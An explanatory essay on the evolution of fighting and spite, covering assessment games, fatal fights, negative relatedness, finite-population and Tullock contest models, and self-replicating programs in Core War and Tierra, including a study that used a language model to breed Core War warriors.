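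Sigurjónsdóttir and Parker found in *Dung fly struggles* that the attacker is almost always larger than the guard, whereas the basic model assumes that the males are interchangeable. How a male fights depends on his size relative to his opponent's, so a theory of these struggles has to include assessment.

Magnus Enquist and Olof Leimar built such a theory in 1983, the sequential assessment game. Neither animal knows at the start which is stronger. Each exchange of blows or pushes gives both a rough reading of the difference, and an animal gives up when its readings so far suggest that it is too likely to lose. Random errors tend to cancel out, and averaging four times as many readings halves the typical error. A difference in strength half as large therefore takes four times as many exchanges to show up as clearly. According to University of Maryland's *Sequential assessment*, the theory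 predicts that fights should last longer and do more harm when the rivals are closely matched.

The 1973 simulation explained limited fighting mainly by the threat of retaliation. Leimar later wrote that fighting is limited in large part because contestants gain information that often lets them settle the conflict with less harm or effort. In a simple case, a funnel-web spider retreats after vibrations in the web reveal that its rival is heavier.

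Strong animals can also win without any assessment, as a study of damselflies illustrates. Jim Marden and Jonathan Waage staged territorial contests between males with different reserves of fat, which fuels these contests. The male with less fat gave up in more than 90% of them, but contests between males with similar reserves did not last longer. Fat is inside the body, and Marden found no link between it and visible traits such as wing span, so the males may have had no way to judge a rival's reserves.

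Mesterton-Gibbons, Marden and Dugatkin therefore modelled a war of attrition in which each male knows only his own reserves. At the ESS, every male is prepared to spend the same share of his reserves, which is at least half. The thinner male always uses up his share first, so the fatter one wins even though neither has assessed the other.

After further contests, the fatter males' success rate fell to 86%. In contests longer than 500 seconds, the difference in fat explained 14% of the variation in length, as the model with assessment predicts, and the loser's reserves explained 29%, as the model without assessment predicts. Both models leave most of the variation unexplained, and American Scientist warns against concluding that the second is twice as likely to be right.

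Animals can also bluff when their opponents cannot judge their strength. Mantis shrimps that have just moulted cannot fight, but they threaten intruders more often than other shrimps do and often drive off much stronger intruders. In Adams and Mesterton-Gibbons's model, a resident that threatens risks worse injury if a stronger intruder attacks. At the ESS, the weakest and the strongest residents threaten and those in between do not. The weakest take the greatest risk by threatening, but they have no other way to keep their shelter.

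### When the future is worth little

An animal that gives up a fight can usually still breed later. Enquist and Leimar (1990), in *The evolution of fatal fighting*, extended their assessment game so that fights can also end in death. They found that an important factor is the balance between the value of the contested resource and the value of the future, meaning the reproduction an animal can still expect outside the contest.

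A simplified version shows why. Let V be the value of the resource and V₀ the value of the future, and suppose that evenly matched animals always fight until one dies. Each averages (V + V₀)/2, while an animal that leaves keeps V₀. Fighting to the death is therefore stable if V is greater than V₀. If the resource is worth 4 and the future 10, fighting yields 7 and leaving yields 10. If the future is worth only 1, fighting yields 2.5 and leaving yields 1. The condition V > V₀ is the same as the condition for Hawks to take over in the Hawk-Dove game, V > C, where the cost of injury, C, is the loser's whole future.

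Knowing a rival's strength is also less useful to an animal with a poor future. If an animal must either leave or fight to the death, it should stay only if its chance of winning is above 71% when its future is worth 10, or above 20% when its future is worth 1. With no future, it should stay if it has any chance of winning. Moore and colleagues (2008) cite the 1990 paper for the prediction that animals will fight without assessing their opponents when they risk a great deal for very valuable resources.

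Relatives need an even poorer future before they fight to the death. Cronin and Monnin (2010), in *Self-sacrifice in 'desperado' contests between relatives*, give the condition as

V₀/V < 1 − r,

where r is the relatedness of the contestants, roughly the chance that a rare gene in one is also in the other through recent common descent. A mutant that gives up then has a chance r of meeting a rival that also gives up, and in that case each gets the prize half the time without a fight. Leaving is therefore worth V₀ + rV/2 on average. Full siblings in most animals have r = 1/2, so with a prize of 4 they should fight to the death only if the future is worth less than 2.

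Adult fig wasps live for one or two days, and females rarely leave the first fig they enter, according to The Conversation's *Every time a fig is born there is a wasp massacre*. Females lay their eggs there or not at all, so they have almost no future breeding to lose in a deadly fight. Dunn and colleagues (2015) note that lethal fights between females are also common among social bees, ants and wasps, with honeybee queens the best-known case.

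The condition treats V₀ as fixed, although V₀ depends on how the rest of the population fights, as Grafen had argued for territories. It also assumes that one of the fighters survives.

Cronin and Monnin examined this second assumption because of the ant *Aphaenogaster senilis*. A colony that loses its queen raises a few replacements, which are full sisters with r = 0.75 because of the way ants inherit their genes. Only one can inherit the colony, and the others have almost no chance of breeding elsewhere, so V₀ is close to zero and they should fight. But the later-born queens give way to the first-born, and workers eventually kill those that gave way.

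A queen that gives way still passes on genes through her sister, which is worth 0.75V to her. If she fights an equal opponent and one of them survives, she can expect (V + 0.75V)/2 = 0.875V. With a probability d that both die, this falls to 0.875V(1 − d), so giving way is better when d exceeds 1/7, or about 14%. Both queens could die if the winner is mortally wounded or if workers kill her after the fight.

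The model does not explain why the second-born queen still did not fight when experimenters removed one of the first-born queen's mandibles. The first-born could no longer bite effectively, so the second-born should have been likely to win with little risk that both would die. Cronin and Monnin suggest that sisters normally differ too little in fighting ability for selection to have favoured assessing it. The workers or the first-born queen may also manipulate the second-born into giving way. Cronin and Monnin built the model to explain this species, so its fit to the ants' usual behaviour is not an independent test.

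## Spite in small populations and head-to-head selection, 1970 to 2004

Spite is behaviour that harms both the attacker and the victim. Hamilton concluded in 1970 that selection could favour it if the victim was less related to the attacker than the average member of the population was.

### How relatedness can be negative

Hamilton's rule gives the condition for a social act to spread. If the act lowers the actor's fitness by c and changes the recipient's fitness by b, selection favours it when

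−c + rb > 0,

where r is the relatedness between the two. An altruist pays c to give a relative a positive b. In spite b is negative, so the left-hand side can be positive only if r is negative too.

Relatedness cannot be negative if it means a share of common ancestry, but it can be if it means similarity compared with some other group. Patel, West and Biernaskie (2020), in *Kin discrimination, negative relatedness, and how to distinguish between selfishness and spite*, derive it from competition for a fixed number of places in the next generation. Bystanders then gain whatever the actor and its victims lose, which is c − b. Let Q₁ be the probability that the actor shares a gene with a victim, and Q₂ the probability that it shares one with a bystander. The act spreads the actor's genes if

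−c + Q₁b + Q₂(c − b) > 0.

Dividing by 1 − Q₂ turns this into Hamilton's rule, with

r = (Q₁ − Q₂)/(1 − Q₂).

If Q₁ is 0.1 and Q₂ is 0.4, r is −0.5. If an actor gives up 1 offspring to reduce its victims' offspring by 4, bystanders have room for 5 more. The net change in copies of the actor's genes is −1 − (4 × 0.1) + (5 × 0.4) = 0.6, so the harmful behaviour spreads.

### Bacteria that poison their competitors

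Spite can work in this way only if the harm misses the actor's relatives and they take the places that open up. Some bacteria meet both conditions with bacteriocins, toxins that kill competing strains. According to *Social evolution in micro-organisms and a Trojan horse approach*, the genes for a bacteriocin are tightly linked to genes for immunity to it, so the toxin mostly harms non-kin. Producing the toxin can be fatal, because cells often have to burst to release it.

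Inglis, Roberts and colleagues (2011), in *Spite and the Scale of Competition in Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, modelled when natural selection favours such toxins. Suppose making the toxin slows a strain's growth by 1%, and the toxin slows a sensitive neighbour's growth by 10%. If a single cell founds each patch of bacteria, producers never meet a sensitive cell, so making the toxin only slows their own growth. If two random cells found each patch, rare producers do about 5% better than average when strains compete only within their patch. When strains compete with the whole population instead, rare producers do 1% worse, because harming a neighbour mostly benefits bacteria in other patches.

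Inglis and colleagues then tested these predictions by growing a toxin-producing strain and a sensitive one in sets of six tubes. Each tube started with either one strain or both. They made competition local by taking the same number of colonies from every tube for the next round, and more global by first mixing the contents of all the tubes, so that tubes with more growth contributed more. Producers did better when competition was local and when tubes contained both strains, as the model predicted.

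This was a fairly demanding test of the effect of local competition, because the two strains started out equally common, which is about where the model predicts that the scale of competition matters least. The strains also differ in other genes, but a mutant of the producing strain that no longer made the toxin helped show that the toxin was the main reason for the difference in growth.

Spite among bacteria can benefit their host. The review *The adaptive evolution of virulence* describes two experimental studies in which mixed-strain infections killed fewer hosts than single-strain infections.

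Clear cases of spite are hard to find outside bacteria and a few insects. *Investigating the effects of social information on spite in an online game* calls examples of evolutionary spite extraordinarily rare. This is partly because biologists can seldom rule out a later benefit to the attacker, and partly because harming strangers is probably seldom the best way to help one's relatives.

### Harm that falls on everyone

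Hamilton also considered animals that harm others without regard to kinship. If relatedness compares a victim with the whole population, and the population includes the actor, then everyone else is slightly less related to the actor than average, because the actor is identical to itself. In a population of N animals, its average similarity to the population is 1/N + Q₁(N − 1)/N. Using this average in place of Q₂ gives

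r = −1/(N − 1).

With ten animals, relatedness (r) is −1/9, so selection favors giving up 1 offspring only if doing so deprives rivals of more than 9. With 1,000 animals, it would have to deprive them of more than 999.

In 1977 Verner suggested that birds hold larger territories than they need to exclude rivals from resources. Knowlton and Parker modeled this idea in 1979, and Rothstein published another model that year. According to *Pairwise Competition and the Replicator Equation* (Morgan and Steiglitz, 2003), in both models selection supports indiscriminate spite only to a small extent and only in small populations.

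Patel and colleagues re-analysed Knowlton and Parker's model and concluded that taking a larger territory is selfish rather than spiteful, because it benefits the owner's offspring. In the model, a larger territory lowers the fertility of its owner and neighbours, which leaves fewer young to compete with those offspring for territories in the next generation. The term −b/(N − 1) looks like a benefit to relatives but measures this gain to the owner's offspring. Once the gain counts towards the owner's fitness, indiscriminate spite cannot evolve.

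Both ways of counting give the same stable territory size, which doubles when the population halves. The dispute is therefore mainly about what to call the behaviour. Krupp has argued for classifying an act by its immediate effects, by which standard an oversized territory would still be spiteful. Patel and colleagues prefer to count total effects, because this separates harm that benefits the actor from harm that can spread only if the actor picks out non-relatives.

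Their claim that true spite always requires such discrimination may be too strong. *The evolution of environmentally mediated social interactions and posthumous spite* describes a model in which individuals damage the environment for later generations, at a cost to their own fitness and regardless of who suffers. This behaviour can evolve even when each local population has 50 members.

Male fig wasps fight over the females inside a fig, and Patel and colleagues note that the fighting becomes much more intense as the number of males in the fig falls. By their definition, this is selfishness if the males do not spare their kin, but it fits the prediction that harming a rival benefits the attacker more when there are fewer rivals.

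### Schaffer's test for small populations

The ESS of Maynard Smith and Price assumes a population so large that one mutant has no effect on the residents' average payoff. Schaffer (1988), in *Evolutionarily stable strategies for a finite population and a variable contest size*, removed this assumption. A strategy passes his test if no single mutant would earn more than the residents. Meeting the mutant changes the residents' payoffs, so a mutant can earn more than they do by lowering their payoffs.

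Suppose four animals compete to reproduce, with a prize of V = 4 and an injury cost of C = 10. Each plays Hawk 40% of the time, the stable level in a very large population, and averages 1.2 per contest. If a mutant that always plays Hawk replaces one of them, it also averages 1.2. But each remaining resident meets the mutant in a third of its contests and averages −1.2 in those, which lowers its overall average to 0.4. The mutant therefore leaves more offspring than the residents, although its payoff is no higher than if it had played as they do.

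To find the stable level, let residents play Hawk with probability P and a mutant with probability q. The mutant's average payoff against a resident is

E(q, P) = [V(1 + q − P) − CqP]/2.

If q rises by a small amount Δ, the mutant's own payoff changes by (V − CP)Δ/2, and the payoff of a resident it meets falls by (V + CP)Δ/2. Each resident meets the mutant in 1/(N − 1) of its contests. The mutant's lead over the residents therefore stays the same when

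(V − CP) + (V + CP)/(N − 1) = 0,

which gives

P = (V/C) · N/(N − 2).

In the running example, P changes with population size as follows:

| Animals competing to reproduce (N) | Hawk moves | Contests that end in injury | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very many | 40% | 16% | 1.2 |
| 100 | 41% | 17% | 1.17 |
| 10 | 50% | 25% | 0.75 |
| 4 | 80% | 64% | −1.2 |
| 3 or 2 | 100% | 100% | −3 |

With four animals, the stable level of fighting leaves every animal worse off than if all had played Dove. A single mutant that always played Dove would raise its payoff from −1.2 to 0.4. But the residents would then win the prize from it without a fight in a third of their contests, and their average would also rise to 0.4. The mutant would have no reproductive advantage, so selection would not favour its restraint. Schaffer showed that a mixed strategy of this kind can resist invasion by any one type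 of mutant, and worked out when two types can start to invade together.

This result holds only if animals compete for a limited number of places in the next generation and N counts the competitors for those places. If four animals live on a small island but their young disperse and compete with thousands of others, N is in the thousands. The same arithmetic applies when an experimenter scores ten programs against each other and copies the best, so each program can gain by lowering the others' scores.

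### Selection by single encounters

In a large population, an animal could still benefit from harming a rival if its survival depended on doing better than the particular opponent it met. Morgan and Steiglitz modelled this case. Pairs of animals meet at random, and the one with the lower payoff may switch to the other's strategy, with a probability proportional to the difference between their payoffs. In animals the switch could mean that the winner's offspring replace the loser, and in people that the loser imitates the winner. If πᵢⱼ is the payoff that counts for type i when it meets type j, then

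dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ Σⱼ xⱼ(πᵢⱼ − πⱼᵢ).

If what counts is each type's average payoff against the whole population, this becomes the ordinary replicator equation. If only the encounter itself counts, πᵢⱼ is aᵢⱼ, the payoff to type i in a contest with type j. Morgan and Steiglitz combined the two by giving the encounter a weight α between 0 and 1 and the population average a weight 1 − α. Substituting this mixture into the equation gives

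dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ [Σⱼ xⱼ(aᵢⱼ − αaⱼᵢ) − (1 − α)f̄],

where f̄ is the population's average payoff. This has the form of the ordinary replicator equation, but each payoff aᵢⱼ has become aᵢⱼ − αaⱼᵢ. Selection thus rewards an animal for lowering its opponent's payoff by 1 as much as for raising its own by α.

In the Hawk-Dove game the adjusted payoffs are:

| | Against Hawk | Against Dove |
|---|---|---|
| **Hawk** | (1 − α)(V − C)/2 | V |
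| **Dove** | −αV | (1 − α)V/2 |

If a share p of the population are Hawks, the average adjusted payoff to Hawks exceeds that to Doves by

[(1 + α)V − (1 − α)pC]/2.

Selection therefore takes the Hawk share to

p = (V/C) · (1 + α)/(1 − α).

Everyone plays Hawk once α reaches (C − V)/(C + V). With V = 4 and C = 10, Hawks make up 49% of the population at α = 0.1, 60% at α = 0.2, and 100% at about α = 0.43.

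At α = 1, Doves disappear even when Hawks are so common that the ordinary replicator equation favours Doves. When a Dove meets a Hawk, the Dove gets 0 and the Hawk gets 4, so the Dove switches to Hawk. Two Hawks that meet do each other great harm, but their average payoffs are equal.

Morgan and Steiglitz checked the formula by simulating 1,000 individuals with V = 0.4 and C = 0.6, for which the threshold is α = 0.2. They started with between 100 and 900 Hawks and ran about 25,000 contests. From every starting point the number of Hawks settled at about the predicted level:

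| Weight on the rival's payoff (α) | Hawks among 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 667 |
| 0.1 | 815 |
| 0.2 | 1,000 |
| 0.4 | 1,000 |

The population took longest to settle at the threshold itself, because there the Doves' disadvantage shrinks towards zero as they become rare.

The simulations confirm the algebra but cannot show how large α is in nature. Morgan and Steiglitz thought α was probably small, because an animal's success usually depends on many encounters. For small α, the Hawk share is roughly (V/C)(1 + 2α), so an α of 0.05 would raise the share from 40% to about 44% in the example.

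Morgan and Steiglitz described their result as spite in Hamilton's sense, because Hawks continue to spread after attacking starts to lower their average payoff. Patel and colleagues' definition would classify the same behavior as selfishness if winners replace losers with their own offspring, because the attacker then gains surviving young.

### One weight for both cases

A small population has the same effect as giving the rival's payoff a weight of

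α = 1/(N − 1).

In Schaffer's test, a mutant T in a population of S gets ahead by increasing

E(T, S) − E(S, T)/(N − 1),

since the payoffs from contests between residents do not depend on what the mutant does. Putting α = 1/(N − 1) into Morgan and Steiglitz's formula turns (1 + α)/(1 − α) into N/(N − 2), as in the formula for finite populations. The weight is 1/9 for ten animals, 1/3 for four and 1 for two. It is also Hamilton's −1/(N − 1) with the sign reversed, because all three calculations measure how much an animal gains in relative terms when it harms one of its competitors.

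In Morgan and Steiglitz's simulations, the finite population adds a weight of only about 0.001. Nearly all the extra aggression comes from selection comparing opponents with each other. A large population therefore restrains aggression only if selection compares each animal with most of the others.

The war of attrition changes by the same factor. An animal that stays a moment longer loses a little fitness, but so does its rival, and the rival's loss now counts in its favour with a weight of α. The average time for which animals are prepared to persist rises from v, the value of the prize, to

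v(1 + α)/(1 − α) = vN/(N − 2).

For a prize of 10 in a population of ten, the average time an animal is prepared to wait is 12.5, and the two contestants together lose an average of 12.5 in fighting, more than the prize is worth. With only two animals in the population, no finite waiting time is stable, because each moment of waiting harms both equally and the one that stays longer takes the prize.

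### Spending more than the prize is worth

Lobbyists, litigants and many animals compete by spending effort that they cannot recover. In 1980 the economist Gordon Tullock modelled such contests by making the chance of winning depend on relative effort. If n rivals compete for a prize V and rival i spends xᵢ, its expected payoff is

Πᵢ = V · xᵢᵐ/(x₁ᵐ + … + xₙᵐ) − xᵢ.

The contest exponent m measures how strongly a contestant's chance of winning depends on its effort. A contestant that puts in twice as much effort as its only opponent wins two thirds of the time at m = 1 and four fifths of the time at m = 2.

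Economists usually look for a Nash equilibrium, in which no player could raise its own payoff by changing its behaviour alone. Suppose that everyone spends x and one rival spends slightly more. Its chance of winning rises at a rate of m(n − 1)/(n²x) for each extra unit. At equilibrium this rate times V equals the unit spent, so

x = mV(n − 1)/n².

If the contest includes the whole population, selection also rewards what the extra unit does to the others. Each of them loses an equal part of the chance that the mutant gains, which is m/(n²x). The mutant's lead over each rival is therefore greatest when V times the sum of the two rates equals 1:

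V[m(n − 1)/(n²x) + m/(n²x)] = 1, so x = mV/n.

With two rivals, a prize of 100 and m = 1, each spends 25 at the Nash equilibrium and keeps an average of 25. At the ESS each spends 50 and keeps nothing on average. If both start at 25 and one raises its spending to 50, it wins two thirds of the time, but its average payoff falls from 25 to 16.7. Its rival's falls further, to 8.3, so the bigger spender leaves more offspring.

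Hehenkamp, Leininger and Possajennikov (2003), in *Evolutionary equilibrium in Tullock contests*, showed that these contests have an ESS and that the rivals may together spend more than the prize is worth, which economists call overdissipation. Total spending at the ESS is mV for any number of rivals, so it exceeds the prize's value, V, whenever m is greater than 1. With n rivals, a single stable level of effort exists only if m is at most n/(n − 1). Two rivals can therefore spend up to twice the prize's value, since m can be as high as 2, while ten can exceed it by at most 11%, since m can be at most 1.11.

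At m = 1.5, for example, two rivals for a prize of 100 each spend 75 and lose 25 on average. If one of them spent nothing, it would avoid the loss, but the other would win every time and gain 25. The animal that spent nothing would do better than before but worse than its rival.

If m is above n/(n − 1), effort has to vary from contest to contest, as it does in the war of attrition. In the extreme case, the highest spender always wins and everyone pays what they spent. At the Nash equilibrium, two rivals for a prize of 100 then each pick an amount at random, spread evenly between 0 and 100, and together they spend 100 on average. At the ESS, the range is 0 to 200 and the average total is 200.

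These figures apply when all the animals that compete to reproduce are in the same contest. If contests of n animals take place within a larger population of N, most residents never meet the mutant, and stable effort is only N/(N − 1) times the Nash level. With the prize of 100 and m = 1, two rivals would each spend 27.8 in a population of ten and 25.03 in a population of 1,000. Small contests therefore raise effort little above the Nash level unless the population is also small.

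Animals and people often do not know how many rivals they face. Gu, Hehenkamp and Leininger (2018), in *Evolutionary Equilibrium in Contests with Stochastic Participation*, assumed that each of n potential rivals takes part with a fixed probability, and found that effort at the ESS is still n/(n − 1) times the Nash level. When rivals instead decide whether to pay a fee to enter, selection can make them enter more often as well as spend more. Their total spending can then exceed the value of the prize for any m, even one below 1.

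Gu and colleagues also cite many laboratory experiments in which people overspent in contests like these. This agrees with the theory but is weak evidence for it, because people may overspend for other reasons. Some may enjoy winning, and others may have spiteful preferences, meaning they care about doing better than their rivals. One of the cited experiments found that impulsivity was the most important factor.

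Sano (2009), in *Imitative Learning in Tullock Contests*, objected to the process that is supposed to lead people to the ESS. It requires them to copy whoever did best, even when everyone is losing and each could do better by staying out. Sano replaced it with an imitation rule he considered more plausible. Under this rule, when m is above 1, the contestants together may spend as much as the prize is worth in the long run, but no more. The objection has less force for animals that inherit their level of effort, since they don't choose whether to keep it.

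Leininger (2019), in *Is it really Overdissipation?*, accepted the predicted effort but argued that the prize is worth more than V. In nature, he wrote, one animal's gain comes out of resources that the others could have used, so each loser in effect gives up V/(n − 1). The difference between winning and losing is then

V + V/(n − 1) = nV/(n − 1).

Putting this value into the formula for the Nash equilibrium gives mV/n, the same effort as at the ESS. Total spending cannot exceed the amount at stake, nV/(n − 1), so by this measure there is no overdissipation. When two rivals compete for a prize of 100, the amount at stake is 200, and with m = 1 they spend a total of 100.

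This explains why the rivals spend so much, but the spending is still wasteful. Each wins half the time whether both spend 50 or both spend 25, so each would be 25 better off if both spent 25.

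## Programs that destroy rival programs: Core War, 1984 to 2026

In the models so far, the modeller decides in advance what an attack does to each side. In Core War, a game that A. K. Dewdney and D. G. Jones published in 1984, one computer program attacks another by overwriting the memory it runs in. People wrote the first of these programs, called warriors, by hand. Researchers later bred them and could then see the ways of attacking and surviving that selection favours when nobody fixes the moves beforehand.

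### How warriors fight

The game takes place in a simulated circular memory, usually of 8,000 cells, in which the last cell adjoins the first. Each cell holds one instruction. The simulator places the warriors at random, and they start with no information about each other's position. They take turns executing one instruction each. Programs and data share the same cells, so a warrior can overwrite any part of the memory, including its rival's instructions and its own.

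A warrior begins with one process, a marker that moves from cell to cell and executes the instruction in each. The process dies if it reaches a DAT, a cell that holds only data. The SPL instruction starts another process, and all of a warrior's processes share its turns. A warrior loses when its last process dies, and the battle is a draw if the time limit comes first. The game is still used as one of the arenas in *CodeClash* (2025), a software engineering benchmark.

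Dewdney's Dwarf is a simple bomber that fills four cells:

1. The first cell holds a number, initially −1.
2. The second adds 5 to that number, which makes it 4.
3. The third writes a DAT that many places beyond the first cell. If Dwarf occupies cells 1 to 4, the DAT lands in cell 5.
4. The fourth sends the process back to the second cell.

The next DATs land in cells 10, 15 and 20. Dwarf drops one every three turns and circles the memory in 4,800 turns. Because the memory has 8,000 cells, a multiple of 5, the bombs then fall in the same places as before and still miss Dwarf. Any rival that stays put and is longer than four cells will be hit. When two Dwarfs fight, each wins 30% of the battles and 40% are draws.

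A replicator survives by copying itself. A loop copies its instructions one at a time, using one counter for the next instruction to copy and another for the destination. The replicator then uses SPL to start a process in the finished copy, which makes further copies. A bomb that kills one copy leaves the others running. But replicators often fail to kill an opponent. They may overwrite it with working instructions instead of DATs, and the opponent's process can then stay alive by executing the replicator's code.

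A scanner finds its target before attacking. It compares pairs of memory cells. Most cells are empty and therefore identical, so a difference suggests that a program is there. The scanner usually fills that area with SPL instructions, which make the victim start endless useless processes. These use up the victim's turns, and once it has nearly stopped, the scanner kills it by overwriting it with DAT instructions.

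Scanners, which can slow down many copies at once, tend to beat replicators. Bombers tend to beat scanners, which are longer and easier to hit, and which waste time attacking the bombs scattered in memory. Replicators tend to beat bombers by outlasting them. Players call scanners scissors, replicators paper and bombers stone, though many good warriors combine two of the types.

Defence alone has seldom been enough to win. In Darwin, a similar game from Bell Labs in 1961, the player with the most surviving programs won. Douglas McIlroy wrote a program that no opponent could kill, but it won only a few games, apparently because it was not aggressive enough.

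### Evolution without a score

The physicist Steen Rasmussen and his colleagues adapted Core War so that programs could evolve. *Core-Evolution* (Rasmussen, Feldberg and colleagues, 1989) described their simulator, later known as Coreworld, which used the game's instructions but had no winners or scores. Whenever a program copied an instruction, the copy could change at random. New processes also appeared at random, so that activity never died out. Each cell held a small, slowly renewed stock of computing power, and an instruction could run only if its neighbourhood had enough. The researchers called a memory with plentiful computing power a "jungle" and one with little a "desert".

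Random changes soon broke the warriors that people had written for tournaments. In deserts, the simulations mostly produced simple loops. In jungles, they sometimes produced stationary clusters of 20 to 100 instructions, mainly SPLs, that supplied one another with processes. From some starting conditions, these cooperative structures took over the whole memory.

Overwriting was as easy in Coreworld as in Core War, yet the structures that Rasmussen and colleagues singled out were good at keeping themselves going. This is only weak evidence that selection favours peaceful behaviour, because processes in Coreworld belonged to no particular program, so it is unclear what counted as a rival, and a structure that destroyed another gained at most space and computing power.

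*An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (Ray, 1991) presented Tierra, a system in which a program could read and execute another's instructions but could not overwrite them. This ruled out Core War's main weapon. The biologist Thomas Ray started with one 80-instruction program that only copied itself, in a memory with room for 60,000 instructions. Once the memory was 80% full, a routine called the reaper began deleting programs, generally the oldest first, although programs that made many errors went sooner. Programs that copied themselves quickly and with few errors therefore became more common, without Ray having to score them.

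Parasites usually appeared within the first few million instructions. One arose when a single bit changed in the label marking the start of the copying routine. The altered label matched the one marking the end of the program, so the mutant measured its own length as 45 instructions and copied only those. Its offspring had no copying routine, but they could find the missing label in a neighbour and run the neighbour's routine to copy themselves.

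According to Ray, such parasites did not directly harm their hosts "except as competitors". They had fewer instructions to copy, so they filled the memory faster, but they could not multiply without hosts nearby. When hosts became scarce, the parasites' searches failed, the errors moved them up the reaper's list, and the hosts recovered. With mutation switched off, the numbers of hosts and parasites rose and fell in a repeating cycle. Some programs of 79 instructions resisted the parasites, but a parasite of 51 instructions later overcame this resistance.

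Other programs, called hyper-parasites, then evolved to exploit the parasites and drove them extinct. When a parasite ran a hyper-parasite's copying routine, the routine kept control and replaced the parasite's record of its own position and length with the hyper-parasite's. From then on, the parasite's processor made copies of the hyper-parasite.

Hyper-parasitism is closer to aggression than parasitism was, since the hyper-parasite takes a resource from a rival and leaves it unable to reproduce. Like Retaliator in the 1973 simulation, a hyper-parasite harms only programs that first intrude on it, but it also benefits immediately, which Retaliator did not, because it gains a second processor.

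After the parasites disappeared, the remaining populations were made up of close relatives. Programs of 61 instructions then spread. They could reproduce only next to similar programs, because each relied on a neighbour to pass control back to it. Later, cheats of 27 instructions settled between them and captured control as it passed.

Ray wrote that programs in such a world can "invent their own fitness functions", unlike those in simulations whose designers decide what counts as success. But his settings still influenced which kinds of harm could benefit a program. He let programs use each other's code, and he studied these communities in detail only under conditions that favoured small programs, which suited parasites with half a genome. Much of the evolution in Tierra did not involve harming rivals. Ray reported in *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms* that programs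 became up to 5.75 times more efficient within a few hours.

Parasites could even preserve variety. Ray ran a community of hosts of 20 sizes for 30 million instructions, and only the eight smallest sizes remained. When he ran the same 20 sizes with a parasite for 35 million instructions, 16 sizes remained, including the parasite's.

### Breeding warriors to win

Ray doubted that Core War programs themselves could evolve. An instruction in Redcode, the game's language, includes numbers that specify which cells it acts on. He estimated that there were about 10¹¹ possible instructions when these numbers were counted, whereas Tierra's language had 32. A random change to a Redcode program therefore almost always breaks it, as Rasmussen and colleagues had seen with tournament warriors.

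Several programmers bred warriors by scoring programs in battle and making altered copies of the best. Unlike in Tierra, programs were copied because they beat opponents. Fulvio Corno, Ernesto Sánchez and Giovanni Squillero were among the most successful breeders. In the early 2000s their system, µGP, produced some of the top performers in the "nano" version of the game, which uses a very small memory. According to *Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026), most of these efforts worked only in small memories.

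Kumar and colleagues, at MIT and the company Sakana AI, returned to the full memory of 8,000 cells and replaced random mutation with a large language model, GPT-4.1 mini. They gave the model a short Redcode manual and an existing warrior, and instructed it to change the program in ways that might improve it. Its changes were far more likely than random ones to produce a working program. The model did not see the results of any battles, and selection still determined which programs were kept.

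Digital Red Queen takes its name from the biological hypothesis that species must keep evolving just to keep up with other evolving species. It starts with one warrior. Each round, it evolves a new warrior that must do well in battles against all the earlier champions together. The best program from that round becomes the next champion and stays unchanged in later rounds.

Within a round, Kumar and colleagues used a method called MAP-Elites, which keeps a varied collection of warriors instead of only the best one. It sorts them into a grid by how many processes they start and how much memory they use. The computer picks a warrior from the grid at random, has the language model alter it, and tests the result in battle. The new warrior enters the square that matches its behaviour if that square is empty or holds a weaker warrior. A mediocre warrior with unusual behaviour can therefore stay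 in the grid long enough to become the ancestor of a good one. The warriors were markedly worse when Kumar and colleagues used a grid with only one square.

### What the score pays for

If n warriors fight for T time steps, the fitness of warrior i is

Fᵢ = Σₜ (n/T) · Aᵢ(t)/(A₁(t) + … + Aₙ(t)),

where A(t) is 1 if a warrior is alive at step t and 0 if it is dead. At every step, the living warriors share n/T equally.

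If four warriors all survive to the end, each scores 1. If one destroys the other three halfway through, it scores 0.5 in the first half and the full 2 points available in the second, totalling 2.5, while its victims score 0.5 each. A warrior that hid while the others destroyed each other would also score 2.5, so the formula rewards outliving rivals, regardless of who kills them.

When one of k living warriors dies, the survivors divide its share equally, each gaining 1/(k − 1) of it. Selection in a small population gives the same weight to a rival's losses, but in Core War the gain is part of the warrior's own score. In a duel the fraction is 1, so the survivor gains everything its opponent loses.

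The scores always add up to n unless every warrior dies, so fighting redistributes the total without reducing it. The same is true of a Hawk-Dove game in which injuries subtract no points, and there Hawks take over. Bombing uses up turns that a warrior could have spent copying or moving, but the scoring has no equivalent of the injuries that keep Hawks at 40% in the running example.

### How well the evolved warriors fought

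Kumar and colleagues first ran single rounds, each against one of 294 warriors written by people. Warriors that the language model wrote without evolution beat an average of 1.7% of the human ones. Warriors picked as the best of eight attempts together beat 22.1%. After 1,000 steps of evolution against each human warrior, the resulting warriors together beat 89.1% and beat or tied 96.3%.

In the last two figures, a human warrior counts as beaten if any evolved warrior beat it, including the one evolved to beat it. On average, a single evolved warrior beat or tied only 27.9% of the human warriors, so selection against one fixed opponent had mostly produced specialists.

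Kumar and colleagues then ran many rounds from each of 96 starting warriors and tested the champions in duels against 317 human warriors. Later champions beat or tied more of the human warriors, although the runs had not trained against them. One champion beat 80% of them, and another combined bombing with replication.

The champions from the 96 runs also grew more alike in behaviour as the rounds went on. Kumar and colleagues measured behaviour by each champion's scores against all the human warriors. They also compared the champions' code, by having another model turn each program's text into a list of numbers, and found that it stayed as varied as before. They likened this pattern to convergent evolution, in which birds and bats evolved wings separately.

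The convergence was weak and appeared only in statistics over many runs. Some of it may simply reflect the warriors' improvement, because warriors that beat most of the same opponents must have similar records. The runs were also less independent than lineages in nature, because they all used the same language model, grid and scoring formula. The lack of convergence in code is harder to attribute to poor measurement. A simple formula based on the same kind of numbers used to compare the code explained about 46% of the variation in how many human-written warriors a program could beat or tie, so those numbers did capture features of the code that matter in battle.

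Kumar and colleagues found 77% fewer rock-paper-scissors cycles among three champions when each new warrior had to fight as many as ten previous champions instead of only the latest. A warrior that fights only the latest champion can win with a strategy that an older champion would have defeated. Coevolution experiments had included older opponents for this reason since the 1990s. Some cycles remained, perhaps because the new warrior fought its predecessors all at once, and a warrior can do well in a group battle without being able to beat each opponent one-on-one.

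The opponents in these runs never adapted to the newcomer, so this was not full coevolution. *Digital Red Queen*, Sakana AI's summary of the work, proposes experiments in which many programs evolve at the same time.

### Whether selection made the programs aggressive

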